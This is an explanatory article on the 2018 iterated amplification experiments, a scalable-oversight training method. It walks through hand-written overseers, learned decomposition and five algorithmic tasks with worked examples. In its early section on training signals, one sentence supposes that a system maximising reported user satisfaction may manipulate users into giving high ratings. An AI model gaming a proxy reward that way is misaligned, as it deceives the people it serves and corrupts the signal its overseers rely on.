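# Amplification experiments on algorithmic tasks with learned decomposition

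## How a model can be trained without correct answers

Iterated amplification is a method for training a machine-learning model on questions whose correct answers nobody can supply. An overseer splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, and the overseer combines the results into an answer that the model learns from. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried the method at OpenAI on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, knew of no other paper that had implemented it.

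Ordinary programs solve all five problems exactly, so the researchers could withhold the correct answers from the network during training and still check its work afterwards. A decomposition is a rule for splitting a question into subquestions and combining their answers. The paper's phrase "learned decomposition" means that a network learned to imitate rules the researchers had written by hand, not that it discovered them.

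### Where a training signal comes from

Training a model requires some measure of how well it is doing, called a training signal. In supervised learning the signal is a label, meaning the correct output for a given input. In reinforcement learning it is a reward, a score for what the model did. Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by where the signal comes from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge whether a car drives well. Neither source works for tasks such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where a single person can neither perform the task nor take in enough of it to judge someone else's attempt. Learning from the eventual outcome, such as several years of economic growth, would be very slow.

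In practice, developers use a substitute that they can measure. In the paper's example, user satisfaction could stand in for long-term benefit to society. A system that maximises reported satisfaction hard enough may manipulate users into giving high ratings. The paper therefore treats the missing signal as a safety problem as well as a limit on what models can learn.

OpenAI's plain-language account, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), names two assumptions under which people could build a training signal from smaller tasks. They are that a person who cannot do the whole task can still identify its smaller parts, and that a person can do the smallest parts unaided. For example, someone defending a network might consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact, then keep dividing the problem until they only have to judge whether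 one line in a log file looks suspicious. The 2018 experiments tested neither assumption, since no human took part in them.

### The agent, the overseer and the overseer's imitator

The agent, written X, is the network that learns to answer questions in one pass. The overseer, H, splits a question and combines the subanswers. H and the copies of X that it consults on one question together form the amplified system, Amplify(X). H is a human expert in the proposal, but the experiments replace the human with a hand-written program, a different one for each problem. The method allows this substitution. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the method as training a model to imitate its own amplified version, and adds in a footnote that the amplified version need not always involve an actual human.

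Multiplication gives a simple picture of how this works, though Evans and colleagues, whose example it is, had not implemented it. Faced with 8 × 17, the overseer asks X for 8 × 10 and receives 80, asks for 8 × 7 and receives 56, and adds the two. The record of the episode is (8 × 17, 8 × 10, 80, 8 × 7, 56, 136). In general the transcript has the form

(Q, Q1, A1, ..., Qk, Ak, A),

where Q is the question, each Qi a subquestion from H, each Ai the answer of X to it, and A the final answer from H. The number k is fixed in advance. H picks the subquestions one after another, so a later one can depend on an earlier answer.

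If H were a person, asking H about every training example would cost far too much, so the team trained a second network, the overseer model H' (which the paper calls the human predictor), to make the choices H would make. H' only has to learn how to split problems and combine answers, not how to solve whole problems, so it should need much less data than X. Each request to the real H counts as an oracle call, and the team tried to make few of them.

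Training consists of four processes that run in parallel:

1. The system samples a question, H answers it with the help of X, and the system stores the transcript.
2. H' trains on the stored transcripts, learning to predict each subquestion and each final answer that H chose.
3. The system samples further questions and lets H' answer them, in place of H, with the help of X. It keeps only the question and the final answer. This is the amplification step.
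4. X trains by supervised learning on these pairs of question and answer. This is distillation: X learns to give in one pass what the amplified system reached in several steps.

X's subanswers change throughout training, so H' must keep learning how H responds to them, and X's targets shift as X improves. Christiano and colleagues therefore used a running average of X over roughly the last 1,000 training batches inside the amplified system, instead of the latest version. Early trials had suggested that this made training more stable.

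### From random answers to hard questions

At the start, X answers at random, so most of the answers H receives are useless. But H can answer some questions without X. Each of the five problems has a context, the large object that all the questions are about, such as a graph. Each also has a set of primitive questions about single facts of that context, such as whether an edge leads from one point to another. H and H' immediately receive the correct answers to primitive questions, without going through X. A question that needs only primitive questions therefore gets a sensible target from the start of training, and X learns to copy it. Slightly harder questions then split into pieces that X gets right, so their targets improve and X learns those as well.

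One can write this as an induction on a question's recursion depth, the number of times it must be split before only primitive questions remain. The overseer answers questions of depth 1 without help. If X correctly answers every question up to depth d and the splitting rule is sound, then Amplify(X) correctly answers questions of depth d + 1, and training on those answers brings X up to depth d + 1. The argument assumes that every split produces questions of lower depth, that H' copies H without mistakes, and that distillation loses nothing. Real networks do not meet the last two conditions exactly.

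Training never has to expand the full tree of subquestions. If every question splits in two, a question of depth 6 rests on 64 primitive ones, and a question of depth 20 on more than a million. Each training target takes only one split, because X has already learned to answer the questions at the levels below. If all goes well, the paper argues, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H.

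OpenAI describes the training in stages, with small tasks first and larger ones built on top of them. The implementation instead mixes deep and shallow questions together, and the deep ones only begin to receive useful targets once X can handle the shallow ones. The mixture has to include every kind of subquestion that H might ask, since X would otherwise never learn to answer them. The team could choose such a mixture directly for the five problems, but in a realistic setting the designer would have to construct one.

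Training also follows a curriculum, starting with small instances and moving to larger ones, here from size 8 to size 64. Christiano and colleagues treat this as a separate matter, because ordinary supervised learning also needed a curriculum to learn these problems in reasonable time. The size grows whenever X reproduces at least 85% of its own training targets, excluding those where H gave up because the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. The schedule can therefore run without anyone knowing whether the targets are right.

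At the end of training, the team discards the decomposition and keeps only X, which answers in one pass and will generally not follow the steps that produced its training data. The paper considers this an advantage because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than looking at the problem as a whole, and X can find a shortcut. Whether X can do the work of a deep decomposition tree in one pass depends partly on the depth of the network.

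### What the researchers supplied

| Element | In the 2018 experiments | Role in training |
|---|---|---|
| H | A hand-written program for each problem | Supplied by the researchers |
| H' | A network | Learns to imitate the subquestions and final answers of H |
| X | A network, trained afresh for each problem | Learns the answers that H' assembles from the subanswers of X |
| Answers to primitive questions | Facts of the context | Supplied, and always correct |
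| Ground-truth labels (correct answers to full questions) | The output of a known algorithm | None for X; they serve to measure X and to train rival networks by supervised learning |

So the training does use correct answers, but X's targets draw on them only for the primitive questions, not for the full questions it is meant to learn to answer. X reads the whole context but at first cannot interpret questions about it. Together with a sound splitting rule, the primitive answers fully determine the correct answer to every full question. In the situation that motivated the experiments, facts alone don't determine the answer. For example, a person comparing two plans for a transit system must also decide which risks are acceptable and how to weigh cost against convenience.

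Labels did influence the training in one indirect way. The team chose the learning rate and added a normalisation layer based on early supervised runs, which presumably used correct answers. This hardly weakens the claim, since a learning rate contains no information about the distance between two points in a particular graph.

### Reading the context once

Both X and H' are versions of the transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Its central operation, attention, computes a new representation of each input item as a weighted mixture of information from the other items, with weights the network learns to set. The original design has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which uses the encoder's result while producing the output.

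In the 2018 version, the encoder receives the context as an unordered set of facts. A graph, for example, becomes a list of pairs of points. Six layers of attention relate these facts to one another. Each question then passes through three more layers that attend to the encoded context, and a small output network produces the answer one symbol at a time, either generating the symbol or copying it from the context. Questions do not attend to each other, because the model should answer each one independently.

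This division saves work because most of the effort of answering goes into understanding the context, and the context's encoding does not depend on the question. Christiano and colleagues could therefore compute the encoding once and reuse it for many questions. By the end of training, each batch held 50 contexts with either 64 or 128 questions each, so 50 encodings were enough for between 3,200 and 6,400 questions. The amplified system reuses the encoding for its subquestions in the same way. According to the paper, reusing the encodings made training about ten times faster.

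Like H, H' works only on the sequence of questions and answers and has no access to the encoded context. The researchers had in mind a practical case in which a human overseer could perhaps split up a question about a hundred-page design document by looking at only small parts of it as needed.

### The missing scoreboard

The training loop closely resembles expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber developed for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). A network, called the apprentice, learns to imitate the moves of an expert, which is a tree search, a program that explores many possible continuations from a position. The trained apprentice then steers the search towards promising moves, which makes the search stronger, and the apprentice learns from the stronger search. AlphaZero uses a similar method. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi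 by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained its network to match the search's move probabilities and to predict the game's result, which the rules score as −1, 0 or +1.

Christiano had drawn this parallel in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, an October 2017 blog post about AlphaZero's predecessor. Tree search corresponds to the amplified system, and the network that predicts the search's choices corresponds to X.

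Iterated amplification differs from AlphaGo Zero in that it has no external objective. The rules of Go determine who wins, even if both players move at random, and the result doesn't depend on how the network evaluates the position. In iterated amplification, what counts as a good answer is implicit in the way H splits questions and combines answers. When a reader raised this difference in the comments on the post, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the experiments. They are best read as a test of whether such a training loop remains stable without an external objective. The test is fairly easy because the answers to primitive questions ground the loop in fact, and a human overseer working on a policy question would have less of this grounding.

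AlphaZero also keeps searching while it plays, whereas the 2018 experiments aimed to train an X that answers without splitting the question. Evans and colleagues proposed to narrow this difference by continuing to allow splitting after training and using the extra computation on hard questions.

### Programs that keep their recursion

In a separate line of research, the trained system still splits up problems when it runs. Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained a network on execution traces, which are step-by-step records of which subprogram a program calls next and with what arguments. When the trained network calls a subprogram, it saves its own state on a stack and resumes when the subprogram returns. Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, changed the traces so that a program could call itself.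 After very few training examples, their networks solved every valid input they tested on addition and three kinds of sorting. Because each call starts from a blank internal state, they could also check a finite set of base cases and reduction rules to prove that a learned program handles inputs of any length.

Full traces provide rich supervision because they contain the entire correct computation. *Divide and Conquer Networks* (Nowak, Bruna and Folqué, 2016) describes a system that trains without them. The system learns one module that splits an input and another that merges partial solutions, and it applies both recursively when it runs. Training still requires correct outputs, or at least a reward.

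In iterated amplification, H' comes closest to these systems because it also learns to split and combine from recorded steps. But its transcripts go only one level down, and their subanswers come from X and may be wrong. X has no recursive structure, and so no base cases or reduction rules to check. A proof like the one Cai and colleagues gave is therefore not available for X, and evidence that it has learned a problem has to come from comparing its answers with the labels withheld from training.

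## Permutation powers, chained assignments and wildcard sums

In three of the five tasks, every question splits into simpler questions of the same kind. A question about applying a permutation 12 times becomes two questions about applying it 6 times. A question about a variable's value becomes questions about the earlier variables it depends on, and a sum over 64 terms becomes two sums over 32. Evans and colleagues describe the splitting rules as having the structure of dynamic programming, in which a program solves the small instances of a problem first and stores the results to avoid solving them again.

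Each task has a size N, which the curriculum raises from 8 to 64. In permutation powering N is the number of elements, in the assignment task it is the number of lines in a short program, and in the wildcard task it is the number of non-zero values in a table. The researchers generated the contexts at random, and 64 elements have about 10^89 permutations, so X will practically never see the same one twice. Memorising answers will therefore not help X, which has to learn how to get from the facts of a new context to an answer.

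### Applying a permutation many times

A permutation σ maps each of N elements to one of the same N elements, and never maps two of them to the same one. σ^k(x) is the element reached by starting from x and applying σ k times. X has to answer questions of the form "What is σ^k(x)?" for k from 2 to 63. The only primitive question is "What is σ(x)?", which takes a single look-up in the context. Christiano and colleagues gave each element a two-letter name using the letters a to h, which allows 64 names. Each fact in the context is a four-letter string, the name of x followed by the name of σ(x).

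H halves the exponent, with one rule for even exponents and one for odd:

σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

Take a permutation of eight elements that sends 1→3, 2→5, 3→6, 4→1, 5→8, 6→2, 7→4 and 8→7, and suppose the question is σ^13(1). Since 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, the odd rule applies:

1. H asks X for σ^6(1) and receives 7.
2. H asks X for σ^6(7) and receives 5.
3. H looks up σ(5) and finds 8, which is the answer.

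Following the arrows by hand for thirteen steps confirms this: 1→3→6→2→5→8→7→4→1→3→6→2→5→8. H has to ask its two questions in order, because the second contains the answer to the first.

The procedure is the same for every permutation, so H' can learn it even though it never sees the whole context. The researchers wrote the exponent in binary, which makes halving it simple. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary. Removing the last digit leaves 110, which is 6, and the removed digit shows whether the extra look-up is needed (1) or not (0). H' therefore has to copy the exponent without its last digit, copy the element, and then repeat the question with the element it got back.

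Each split removes one binary digit from the exponent, so the exponents fall into five recursion levels. At the lowest level, where k is 2 or 3, H needs only look-ups and never consults X.

| Exponent k | Binary digits | Recursion depth | Share of training questions | Share if every k were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 2 | 1 | 20% | 3% |
| 4–7 | 3 | 2 | 20% | 6% |
| 8–15 | 4 | 3 | 20% | 13% |
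| 16–31 | 5 | 4 | 20% | 26% |
| 32–63 | 6 | 5 | 20% | 52% |

The shares are equal because Christiano and colleagues first picked the number of binary digits in k, from two to six, and then filled in the digits after the leading 1 at random. If they had drawn k evenly from 2 to 63, more than half the questions would have come from the deepest level, where the targets are useless at the start, and only about one in thirty from the level that X can learn immediately.

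Their choice also makes the subquestions resemble the training questions. If k is between 32 and 63 and has random lower digits, then half of k is between 16 and 31 and also has random lower digits. A permutation never sends two elements to the same place, so if x is a uniformly random element, σ^k(x) is too. The second subquestion is therefore also a typical question from the level below, as long as X answers the first correctly.

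How quickly correct answers can reach the hard questions depends on the decomposition rule that the researchers supply. Instead of halving k, H could soundly remove one application at a time, using σ^k(x) = σ(σ^(k−1)(x)), and ask X only one question per split. But X would then have to master 62 levels in turn to reach k = 63, compared with five under halving.

### Unrolling the halving rule

Suppose H had no X to consult and had to apply its own rule to every subquestion until only look-ups remained. This is called unrolling the decomposition in full. Let L(k) be the number of look-ups it takes to find σ^k(x) this way. The two rules give

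L(1) = 1, L(2k) = 2L(k), L(2k+1) = 2L(k) + 1,

and it follows that L(k) = k for every k. For σ^13(1), the unrolled rule makes two calls to σ^6, each of which makes two calls to σ^3, each of which takes three look-ups. That is twelve look-ups, and the final one makes thirteen. They are the same thirteen steps as before, in the same order.

Halving the exponent saves work only if σ^6 is already available for whichever element H asks about. Remembering the answer to one question is not enough, since knowing σ^6(1) does not directly give σ^6(7). A conventional program would have to store a table of σ^6 for all the elements, whereas the amplified system uses X in place of that table. One amplified step takes two calls to X and at most one look-up, whether the exponent is 4 or 63.

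### Programs that use a variable twice

The context of the assignment task consists of a function f and a program. The function is given as a table, and it takes two numbers from 1 to 8 and returns a number from 1 to 8. Each of the program's N lines defines one variable, either as a constant (x := 7) or as the result of f on two earlier variables (x := f(y, z)). At full size, the table has 64 entries and the program has 64 lines, for a total of 128 facts. X has to answer the question "What is the value of x?" The paper calls this task "sequential assignments" when describing the tasks and "expression evaluation" when counting the oracle calls.

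This task has two kinds of primitive question, "What is the definition of x?" and "What is f(a, b)?" H first looks up the definition of x. If it is a constant, H returns it. If it is f(y, z), H asks X for the values of y and z, then looks up f for those values.

A program in which each line uses the previous variable twice makes the cost of unrolling easy to see:

```
v1 := 3
v2 := f(v1, v1)
v3 := f(v2, v2)
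v4 := f(v3, v3)
```

Suppose that f(3, 3) = 5, f(5, 5) = 2 and f(2, 2) = 7. A person working from top to bottom writes down 3, 5, 2 and 7, and consults the table for f three times. Someone who starts from v4 and unrolls the decomposition without writing anything down evaluates v3 twice, v2 four times and v1 eight times, and consults the table seven times. Each further line doubles the work. In a program of 64 such lines, the unrolled recursion would require 2^63 evaluations of v1, or about nine billion billion, whereas working from the top would take 63 look-ups.

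Working from the top is fast because each value stays on the page once it has been found. H stores nothing and relies on X's learned answers instead. To find v4, it looks up the definition, asks X for v3 twice, receives 2 both times, and looks up f(2, 2). The step for v64 would also take two look-ups and two calls to X. Christiano and colleagues similarly regard their method, expert iteration and some forms of reinforcement learning as analogues of dynamic programming in which neural networks replace look-up tables.

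The comparison is imperfect because a stored result is useful for only one program, and X meets a new program in every context. Its weights therefore cannot contain the value of v3. X can learn in training how to find such values from the definitions and the table, but it has to do this in a single pass, without being able to write down 3, 5 and 2 as a person would.

The researchers trained X on random programs, not specifically on doubling chains. To generate a program, they put the variables in a random order, gave each of the first √N variables a random constant, and defined every later one as f of a random pair of earlier variables. A full-size program therefore starts with 8 constants, followed by 56 applications of f. Since a variable can depend on any earlier variable, not just the one on the previous line, most branches of the tree reach a constant quickly.

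Let a(n) be the average number of constants, counting repeats, read when fully unrolling the nth variable. For the first eight variables, a(n) = 1. Each later variable depends on two random earlier variables, so a(n) is twice the average of a(1) to a(n−1), which gives a(n) = 2n/9 for n above 8. In a 64-line program, unrolling the last variable reads about 14 constants on average, and unrolling a randomly chosen variable reads about 7.

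The paper says that using the decompositions directly as recursive algorithms is not efficient for any of the tasks, and OpenAI wrote that piecing the answers together by hand would take exponential effort. For assignments, both statements hold in the worst case, as the doubling chain shows, but the figures above show that an ordinary computer could unroll the typical training question almost instantly. The results on this task are therefore much stronger evidence that X can learn values nobody gave it than that it can compress enormous trees, because such trees rarely came up.

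Each question is about a randomly chosen variable. At full size, one in eight questions is about a constant, compared with one in four at size 16, and H can answer these by looking up a single definition. Every batch therefore contains some questions with reliable targets. All the variables that H might ask about are also in the pool of training questions, although H asks about the early ones more often because more later lines can refer to them.

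### Sums over a pattern

The third task uses a different function f, which assigns −1, 0 or 1 to each of the 64 strings of six binary digits. Each question is a pattern such as `0**1*0`, in which each asterisk is a wildcard that matches 0 or 1, and its answer is the sum of f over all matching strings. A pattern without wildcards is a primitive question because it matches only one string.

H replaces the first wildcard with 0 and asks X for the sum, does the same with 1, and adds the two answers. For example, the pattern `0**1*0` matches eight strings. Suppose f is 1 for 000110 and 001100, −1 for 010100, and 0 for the other five. X returns 2 for `00*1*0` and −1 for `01*1*0`, so H answers 1.

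Unlike in permutation powering, neither subquestion depends on the answer to the other. Combining the answers is harder, though, because H' has to learn from the transcripts how to add two numbers. In the permutation and assignment tasks, it only has to copy out something it has already received.

Each wildcard doubles the number of matching strings, so fully decomposing a pattern with w wildcards ends in 2^w look-ups. A pattern with six wildcards needs 64 look-ups, with 62 intermediate questions between them and the original question. Each amplified step involves two subquestions, however many wildcards the pattern has.

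A single sum over a full table needs all 64 look-ups, since any exact method has to take every value into account. But computing each sum from scratch repeats work when there are many questions about the same table. There are 665 patterns with at least one wildcard. Unrolling each one separately would take 3,367 additions, while a program that stored and reused every sum could take only 665, one for each pattern. Both numbers are small, and the growth is exponential only in the number of wildcards, which never exceeds six.

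In the wildcard sum task, the size N sets how many of the 64 values are non-zero, so a table of size 8 has 56 zeros and a table of size 64 has none. The context lists only the non-zero values, and X has to learn that a missing string counts as 0. Patterns have up to six wildcards at every size, just as the exponents in permutation powering go up to 63 at every size. In both tasks, the curriculum gives X more facts but doesn't make the questions deeper. Larger instances also allow deeper recursion only in the assignment task.

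Small tables also make some questions easy to guess. With 8 non-zero values, about 77% of the sums over a single wildcard are 0, and a network could get these right by always answering 0. A blind guess succeeds one time in 64 on a permutation of 64 elements and one time in eight on assignments, so equal accuracies on different tasks don't necessarily reflect equal amounts of learning.

To draw a question, the researchers first chose the number of wildcards, from one to six with equal probability, and then a random pattern with that many. One question in six therefore asks for the sum of the whole table. Drawing evenly from all 665 patterns would have skewed the mixture toward easier questions, the opposite of the skew from drawing exponents evenly. Of the 665 patterns, 432 have one or two wildcards and only one has six, so X would rarely have trained on the hardest question.

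The answers range from −64 to 64, and Christiano and colleagues gave each whole number in that range its own symbol. They note that most of these symbols are rarely needed and that the model does not use them. Large sums are rare because positive and negative values largely cancel. If 64 values are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, their sum has a standard deviation of 8 and is more than 24 away from zero in only about one in 500 tables.

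### Why wrong answers cannot support each other

In permutation powering, each split reduces the number of binary digits in the exponent. In the assignment task, it reduces the variable's position in the program, and in wildcard sums, the number of wildcards. None of these numbers can decrease forever, so every chain of subquestions ends in primitive questions after a finite number of splits, and no question can depend on itself.

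This is useful for a training method that has no correct answers to compare with. If X agrees with Amplify(X) on every question and H' has learned the splitting rule perfectly, then X must be right about everything, by the same induction on recursion depth that explains how correct answers spread during training.

A rule that did not make progress would offer no such guarantee. Imagine a program in which two variables refer to each other:

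```
x := f(y, y)
y := f(x, x)
```

If f(1, 1) = 2 and f(2, 2) = 1, then x = 2 and y = 1 satisfy both lines, but so do x = 1 and y = 2. If f(3, 3) = 4 and f(4, 4) = 3 as well, there are two more solutions. X could learn any of these solutions and match its own training targets completely, and no look-up would contradict it. The researchers excluded circular references by letting each variable refer only to earlier ones.

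Because the questions have no circular dependencies, the curriculum's 85% test is also somewhat informative, even though it compares X only with its own targets. X cannot reach full agreement in these tasks by settling into a consistent error, though 85% agreement does not prove that its answers are correct. Each target also depends only on X's answers to simpler questions, so random answers about σ^50 do not affect the target for any question about σ^25 or σ^12.

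## Labels in forests and shortest paths in graphs

Finding the shortest route between two points in a graph is harder to split up than applying a permutation. Once the first step is known, the rest of the route is a shorter problem of the same kind, but finding that first step is most of the difficulty. In the two graph tasks, H therefore asks X the same question it is trying to answer, and uses look-ups and further questions to try to improve on the reply.

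A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that join pairs of them. Each edge runs in one direction in the shortest-path task, but edges have no direction in the union find task. The union find graph is a forest, which means it has no loops. Each separate connected piece of the forest is called a component.

| | Union find | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|
| Context | An undirected forest with N vertices and √N components, and one labelled vertex in each component | A directed graph with N vertices and 2N edges |
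| Facts at N = 64 | 56 edges and 8 labels | 128 edges |
| Questions for X | Which label belongs to x's component? What is one vertex on the way from x to the labelled vertex? How many steps separate x from the labelled vertex? | How far is it from x to y? Which vertex comes first on the shortest route from x to y? |
| Primitive questions | What is a random neighbour of x? Are x and y connected? Does x have a label, and if so which? | What is a random neighbour of x? Is there an edge from x to y? |

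Christiano and colleagues begin every question with a symbol for its kind, because X has to answer several kinds of question about each graph. In the directed graph, a neighbour of x is a vertex that x has an edge to. H can ask for a random neighbour but not for a full list. In the question "Are x and y connected?", "connected" presumably means joined by an edge, since the other primitive questions also concern single facts.

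### Finding a component's label

Union find is named after a standard method for tracking which items belong to the same group. A program stores each group as a tree in which every item points to a parent, and it identifies the group by following the pointers to the root. In the main text of the 2018 paper, X is given a rooted forest on 64 vertices and must find the root of the tree containing x. The appendix describes a different task, in which one vertex in each component carries a label from 1 to 8 and X must find that label. Only the appendix lists the questions and look-ups, so the researchers presumably ran that version.

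Because the forest is undirected, H can find a neighbour of x but can't tell from the edge whether that neighbour is closer to the labelled vertex or farther from it. If every vertex pointed to its parent, H could look up the parent of x and ask X for the parent's root, which would always bring H one step closer to the answer.

H gets the direction from X instead. Suppose a component is a chain p–q–r–s, s has the label 4, and the question is which label p's component has. H asks X for a vertex on the path from p to a labelled vertex and receives r. It then asks X for the label of r's component, receives 4, and answers 4. This is a simplified version of the decomposition. Christiano and colleagues do not give the full version, and say only that it uses similar ideas to the shortest-path procedure.

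The question about distance probably keeps H from relying on circular answers. Suppose X answers that the path from p leads through q, that the path from q leads through p, and that both belong to a component labelled 5. H would then copy the label for p from q and the label for q from p, so both wrong answers would match their own training targets. The same problem arises in the assignment task when two variables are defined in terms of each other. Distances reveal the mistake, because p and q cannot each be closer to the label than the other.

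### Finding a distance

The paper gives the shortest-path procedure in full. To find the distance from x to y, H takes these steps:

1. H looks up whether there is an edge from x to y. If there is, it answers 1.
2. Otherwise, H asks X for the first vertex on the path from x to y. Call the reply z.
3. H looks up whether there is an edge from x to z. If there isn't, it answers "?".
4. H asks X for the distance from z to y, adds 1, and returns the result.

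In a graph with the edges s→a, s→b, a→c, c→t and b→t, the shortest route from s to t goes through b and has length 2, while the route through a and c has length 3. If X proposes a as the first vertex and correctly gives the distance from a to t as 2, H answers 3, which is the length of a real route but not of the shortest one.

The look-up in step 3 checks that the graph has an edge from s to the vertex X proposes. Suppose X proposed c as the first vertex. The distance from c to t is 1, so without the look-up H would answer 2, which happens to be correct even though no edge leads from s to c. Without the look-up, X could also always propose a vertex next to the target, and H would then answer 2 for every distance greater than 1. With the look-up, H answers "?" when the edge from s is missing.

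The vocabulary of all five tasks includes "?", which H returns when the subanswers are inconsistent or inconclusive. This symbol must be a common target early in the shortest-path task. Training starts with graphs of size 8, in which about a quarter of the pairs (x, y) have an edge from x to y. If X proposes vertices at random, three quarters of its proposals for the remaining pairs fail the look-up, so H answers "?" to more than half of all distance questions. X can learn to predict these replies without learning anything about routes, which is why the researchers excluded them from the accuracy figure that controls the curriculum.

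### Improving on X's first step

H could not get from 3 to 2 in the example by asking about distances alone. It also has to improve X's choice of first vertex, which it does with a second procedure. Asked for the first vertex on the path from x to y, H proceeds as follows:

1. H asks X the same question and calls the reply z.
2. H obtains a second candidate, w. It chooses at random between asking X the same question again and looking up a random neighbour of x.
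3. H looks up whether z and w are really neighbours of x.
4. If neither is, H returns a random neighbour of x. If only one is, H returns that one.
5. If both are, H asks X how far each of them is from y and returns the closer one.

In the printed text, H's last step is to compare the two candidates' distances "from z", but z appears to be a misprint for y. The vertex z is itself one of the candidates, and if H measured distances from it, the target y would play no part in the choice. Since edges are directed, the relevant distance is from each candidate to y.

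In the example, X proposes a as the first vertex from s to t, and H draws b as the random neighbour. Both are neighbours of s. X gives the distance to t as 2 from a and 1 from b, so H returns b as the training target, which is better than X's own answer. Once X has learned to give b as the first vertex, step 4 of the distance procedure also gives the correct distance, 1 + 1 = 2.

H will not draw b every time. Suppose X always answers a at first. H looks up a random neighbour half the time, and half of those neighbours are b, so only a quarter of the targets are b. If p is the share of X's answers that are b, the share of b among the targets is

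1 − (1 − p)(3 − 2p)/4,

because H returns a only when both candidates are a. If X learns to give b as often as its targets do, and the distances stay correct, this share goes from 0 to 25%, then to 53%, 77%, 92% and 98%. The figures describe what happens over many similar questions, since X practically never sees the same graph twice.

The calculation assumes that X samples each answer with the probability it has learned. If X always gave its most probable answer, a share of 25% would never make it switch from a to b. Asking the same question twice in step 2 makes sense only if the replies can differ, in which case the comparison favours good answers that X already gives occasionally. Without random neighbours, second requests would raise a share of 5% to nearly 10% in one round but leave a share of zero unchanged. The random neighbours introduce answers that X never gives.

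They also get training started. X's early proposals usually fail the look-ups, so many of its first targets are random neighbours of x. X can learn from these to name a vertex one step away, although not yet one that leads to y.

The procedure has one flaw if taken literally. Christiano and colleagues define the distance from a vertex to itself as the length of the shortest cycle through it, not as 0. Suppose x has edges to both y and w, and w also has an edge to y. To find the first vertex on a shortest path from x to y, H would compare the distances to y from y itself and from w. The first is at least 2 in a graph without self-loops and the second is 1, so H would wrongly return w. The error does not affect any distances, because H checks for an edge from x to y before asking for a first vertex when computing a distance. It affects only the 3% or so of pairs joined directly by an edge.

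### The likeness to policy improvement

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function estimates how well things will go from a given situation. Policy improvement means looking one step ahead, using the value function to compare the available actions, and changing the policy to favour the better one. X's answers about the first vertex are a policy for moving through the graph, and its answers about distance serve as a value function, where smaller numbers are better. H compares two first steps and returns the better one.

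*An operator view of policy gradient methods*, by Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux, describes a family of reinforcement learning methods as two alternating operations. The first maps a policy to a better one, and the second finds the closest policy to that one that the model can represent. Amplification and distillation correspond to these two operations here. H's comparison produces better first steps than X would, and training then brings X as close to those steps as the network allows.

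In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano describes AlphaGo Zero as converging towards a policy that its tree search can no longer improve. Its value function learns from who won each game, whereas X's distance estimates learn from its other distance estimates plus 1. The latter resembles the Bellman update, which Q-learning uses to revise the estimated value of an action from the estimated values one step later. Only distances of 1 come directly from the graph.

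Random neighbours correspond to exploration, which means trying actions that the current policy does not favour. Exploration is needed even when the search is strong, as in AlphaZero. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, point out that AlphaZero can fail to improve its policy network if the search does not visit every action at its starting position. To address this, they sample actions without replacement, so the search never draws the same action twice. H has no such safeguard, and when X always proposes a, three quarters of H's comparisons are between a and itself. H still improves X's answers on average, because over many questions every neighbour has a chance of being drawn.

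### When X's distances are wrong

H has only X's estimates of distance to compare, so errors in them can lead it to the wrong choice. If X put the distance from b to t at 4 in the example, H would reject b and train X to keep answering a. This mistake would soon disappear, because b has an edge to t and H finds their distance with a look-up. Mistakes about vertices further apart last longer, because X learns distances of 1 first, which H can then use to correct distances of 2, and so on. In a random graph with 64 vertices and 128 edges, a route between two vertices averages around five steps.

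Underestimates do more harm than overestimates. An overestimate makes H pass over a good vertex, but H may still find another route that is just as short. When an underestimate leads H to choose a bad vertex, the error affects the distance computed for every vertex whose route goes through it.

Low estimates can also take a long time to correct. Suppose the only edges from p and q lead to each other, so neither has a route to t, but X puts both at distance 1 from t. H finds no edge to t, so it adds 1 to the other vertex's distance, and both targets become 2. Once X learns these, the targets become 3, then 4, and so on. No pair of numbers is consistent, so the only stable answer is "?". The paper doesn't explain how H handles pairs without a route, but if the researchers allowed any random arrangement of 128 edges, about eight of the 64 vertices would have no outgoing edge, and questions about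 such pairs would have been common.

When a route exists, X must give the correct distance if its answers match their targets on every question, whichever neighbour H draws, and H treats "?" as further away than any number. Suppose X gives the distance from x to y as 5. Its first vertex must then be a real neighbour at a stated distance of 4, the next at 3, and so on until an edge leads to y. A route of length 5 therefore exists, so the true distance cannot be greater than 5. If there were a shorter route, the next neighbour at some vertex along it would have a smaller stated distance to y than the neighbour X chose. H would sometimes draw that neighbour and return it, so X's answer would not match its target.

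The second half of this argument depends on the random neighbours. If H only compared X's own proposals, X could answer a and 3 in the example forever, and every answer would match its target. The look-ups would guarantee that the route exists, but not that it is the shortest.

### The textbook recursion

Evans and colleagues explain the shortest-path task with a simpler rule, which they call similar to the "slightly more complicated" decomposition of 2018. It is the recursion that a dynamic programming algorithm uses:

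D(s, t) = min { D(s, x) + 1 : x has an edge to t }

Here D(s, t) is the length of the shortest path from s to t, and the 1 counts its last edge. In the example, edges lead into t from c and b. The distance from s is 2 to c and 1 to b, so the candidate paths to t have lengths 3 and 2, and the answer is the shorter length, 2.

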